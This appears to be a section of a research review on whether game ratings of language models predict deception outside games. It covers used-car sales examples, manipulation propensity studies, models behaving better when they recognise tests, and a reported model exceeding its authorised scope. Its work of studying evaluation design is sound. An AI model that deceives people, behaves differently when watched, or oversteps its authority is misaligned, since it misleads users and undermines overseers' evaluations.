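The table separates the two properties with the example of a model that sells used cars, under instructions that do not mention lying.

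| | Inclined to deceive unasked | Not inclined to deceive unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Able to deceive | It tells a buyer that a worn gearbox is new, and the buyer believes it | It describes the gearbox honestly, but wins as mafia when a game gives it that role |
| Unable to deceive | It says that the gearbox is new, then mentions that it needs replacing | It describes the gearbox honestly, and gives itself away when it plays as mafia |

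A game that assigns an agent the role of liar can help show whether the agent is able to deceive, but not whether it would deceive a buyer outside the game, because any agent given that role is supposed to lie.

To learn whether a model is inclined to deceive, researchers have to let it choose whether to do so. A bargaining game could do this if the prompt never mentioned bluffing and honest players could also do well. *Four Bridges* provides this kind of evidence, because its models deceived one another in a game without being told to. Even then, an instruction to win may lead a model to treat deception as part of the game.

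### Evidence from outside games

A game rating could predict dishonest behaviour in general only if models had a stable tendency towards it. The evidence so far suggests that they may not. Dementaviciute and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Zaman and colleagues, who ranked six models by how often they manipulated others in each of six environments and concluded that models have no stable propensity to manipulate. The average rank correlation between environments was 0.055, which is close to zero. Each correlation is rough because it is based on only six models, but the average covers fifteen pairs of environments.

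Refusing a harmful request is not a reliable sign of a model's inclinations either. Kowal and colleagues found that models often tried to persuade people on harmful topics that the models would have refused to help with directly. They measured whether a model attempted persuasion, regardless of whether it succeeded. Most games instead measure success, without recording whether the model chose the method.

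Tests of inclination also have to account for models recognising that they are being tested. A game prompt lists the roles and the conditions for winning, which makes it clear that the situation is artificial. A test of unprompted deception usually hides its purpose, for example by giving the model an ordinary office task in which a lie would help. If the model recognises the test anyway, it may behave better than it would in real use. A model may also mistake a real negotiation for an exercise and bluff on the assumption that nobody will be harmed. Researchers can estimate how much recognising a test changes behaviour by running the same task with and without clues that it is a test. Comparing a game with an office task would not isolate this effect, because the two also differ in their rules and rewards.

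The evidence that models can influence people is much better. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This answers one doubt about games, because the listeners were people and donating cost them money. But persuading someone to donate need not involve deception, and success at it doesn't show what a model would do unasked.

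Some developers' safety evaluations include simple games of influence, such as two that OpenAI published in 2024. In MakeMePay, the model plays a con artist who tries to talk another model into donating money. In MakeMeSay, it tries to get another model to say a codeword without noticing the trick. Developers report such tests as measures of persuasion, according to Dementaviciute and colleagues, so the results are evidence of ability. They can't show whether a model is inclined to manipulate, because both tests instruct it to. Developers have since added manipulation to the capabilities they evaluate before release, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the risks that providers of the most capable models commit to assessing.

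Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in the company's internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). People hope tests of strategic conduct will predict this sort of behaviour outside games, although a model can exceed its authority without deceiving anyone.

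None of the game ratings discussed here predicted it. Game Arena's November leaderboard includes two related models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, but not GPT-6.1 Astra. The earlier GPT-6 Astra came first in poker, fourth in bargaining and ninth in the Coin Game. Patel's ranking, which put GPT-6 Astra first at Blood on the Clocktower, appeared in November, after OpenAI's decision. An earlier ranking wouldn't have helped much either, because it would have shown that a related model played well, and some models that follow instructions also play well.

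The games also barely test whether an agent respects limits, partly because the harness accepts only legal moves. A player has almost no opportunity to act outside its authority, and could read another player's secret role only if the software had a fault. To test whether an agent respects limits, a game would need to make forbidden actions possible and record whether the agent takes them. For example, it could leave the other side's private notes in a file that the agent can open.

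To test directly whether game ratings predict behaviour elsewhere, researchers could take ratings published before a set of models went into wide use and measure how often each model then deceived people in ordinary tasks. They could then check whether the ratings improved a forecast based on general capability alone. About 40 models would be enough to detect a fairly strong relationship, but not a weak one.

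### Prompts, harnesses and scoring

Even within the same game, how well a rating predicts results depends on the set-up staying the same. Game Arena's organisers re-ran eight of the original 23 models with a revised harness and added new opponents. Of the 148 pairs that included a re-run model, 32 (22%) changed order, compared with 2% of the other pairs. One model moved eight places. If a new harness can change rankings this much within the same ten games, a move to a different prompt, a different task and human users could easily change them more.

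The prompt also affects how deception sounds, as Cui and colleagues found when they gave the same models a villager's and a wolf's instructions. A detector trained on wolves given one prompt may therefore have learned the style that prompt produces. Researchers could check this by training the detector on games with one set of instructions and testing it on games with another.

Rankings also depend on the scoring rule. Shadarevian and colleagues ranked models by chips won, because they had prompted the models to maximise expected chips. When they counted only wins and losses, the new ranking correlated at 0.77 with the original. An agent that wins many small pots and loses a few large ones can rank high on wins and losses but low on chips.

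### Familiar strategies and invented rules

Popular games have another weakness as tests, because players have written about them for decades. Mafia players call accusing one's own partner to gain trust "bussing", and the sacrifice of the Baron in Patel's game is a version of this tactic. The model still needed skill to use it at the right moment and to predict how the Undertaker would react. But the game is weaker evidence that the model could devise a new deception in a situation that nobody has described.

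Invented rules can reduce this problem. The generator in *GENSTRAT* varies the deck, the order of betting, the auctions and what players may see. It discards games in which one seat has too large an advantage or some rules hardly ever matter. It kept 2,000 of the 12,351 games it generated, and the researchers picked 50 that differed from one another as much as possible.

One of these games has eight cards, the 10, jack, queen and king in two suits. Each player gets three private cards and 10 chips. Between two rounds of betting, a player may look at one of the opponent's cards, at a 50% risk of losing a chip. A pair of jacks adds 3 points to the final hand, and each king subtracts 3. No strategy guide covers this game, so a model has to work out when a look is worth the risk.

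New rules prevent a model from reciting a solution but still let it apply general knowledge of poker, which is the kind of transfer Shadarevian and colleagues want to measure. They computed exact solutions for 27 games. Frontier models matched perfect play against these solutions, while weaker models lost. Because the rules were new, memorised answers are not a good explanation for the frontier models' success. Forfeits are not a good explanation either, because the software replaced each unreadable move with a random legal one, and it did so for at most 0.33% of any model's moves.

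The method has not yet solved the problem for social games. Each match was a single deal between players who could not talk and had no memory of earlier deals, and reasoning about the opponent did not yet help. An invented hidden-role game would be a better test of deception. Renaming the mafia would not be enough, because a model could still recognise the game and use the same tactics. The designers would have to change who knows what and how each side wins, so that familiar advice, such as to accuse a partner, might be wrong.

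### Opponents that are all language models

Almost all of these ratings come from games in which language models play other language models. A tactic can succeed in these games because it exploits a tendency that models share. For example, friendly messages may have led the models in TERMS-Bench to concede too much. An agent that learned to send such messages might rise in an arena's rankings but gain nothing from them against an experienced human buyer.

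Persuasion research has compared simulated listeners with people more often. Dementaviciute and colleagues report that automated scores agree well with human judgements of written arguments, but that agreement is mixed when the task is to measure changes in what people believe or do. Measuring those changes is closer to what happens in a negotiation or a game of Mafia.

In studies with people, as in arenas with the error-survival confound, basic competence can look like skill. In a large 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, larger models persuaded people more than smaller ones did, but most of that advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for simple requirements such as staying on topic.

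An experiment could test how much a model's results depend on its opponents. Researchers would rank a dozen models in games played only by models, then rank them again in the same roles in games where all the other players are people. If the two rankings agreed, cheap games between models could replace expensive ones with people. The experiment would need several different groups of people, because a model that fools newcomers may fail against players with years of experience.
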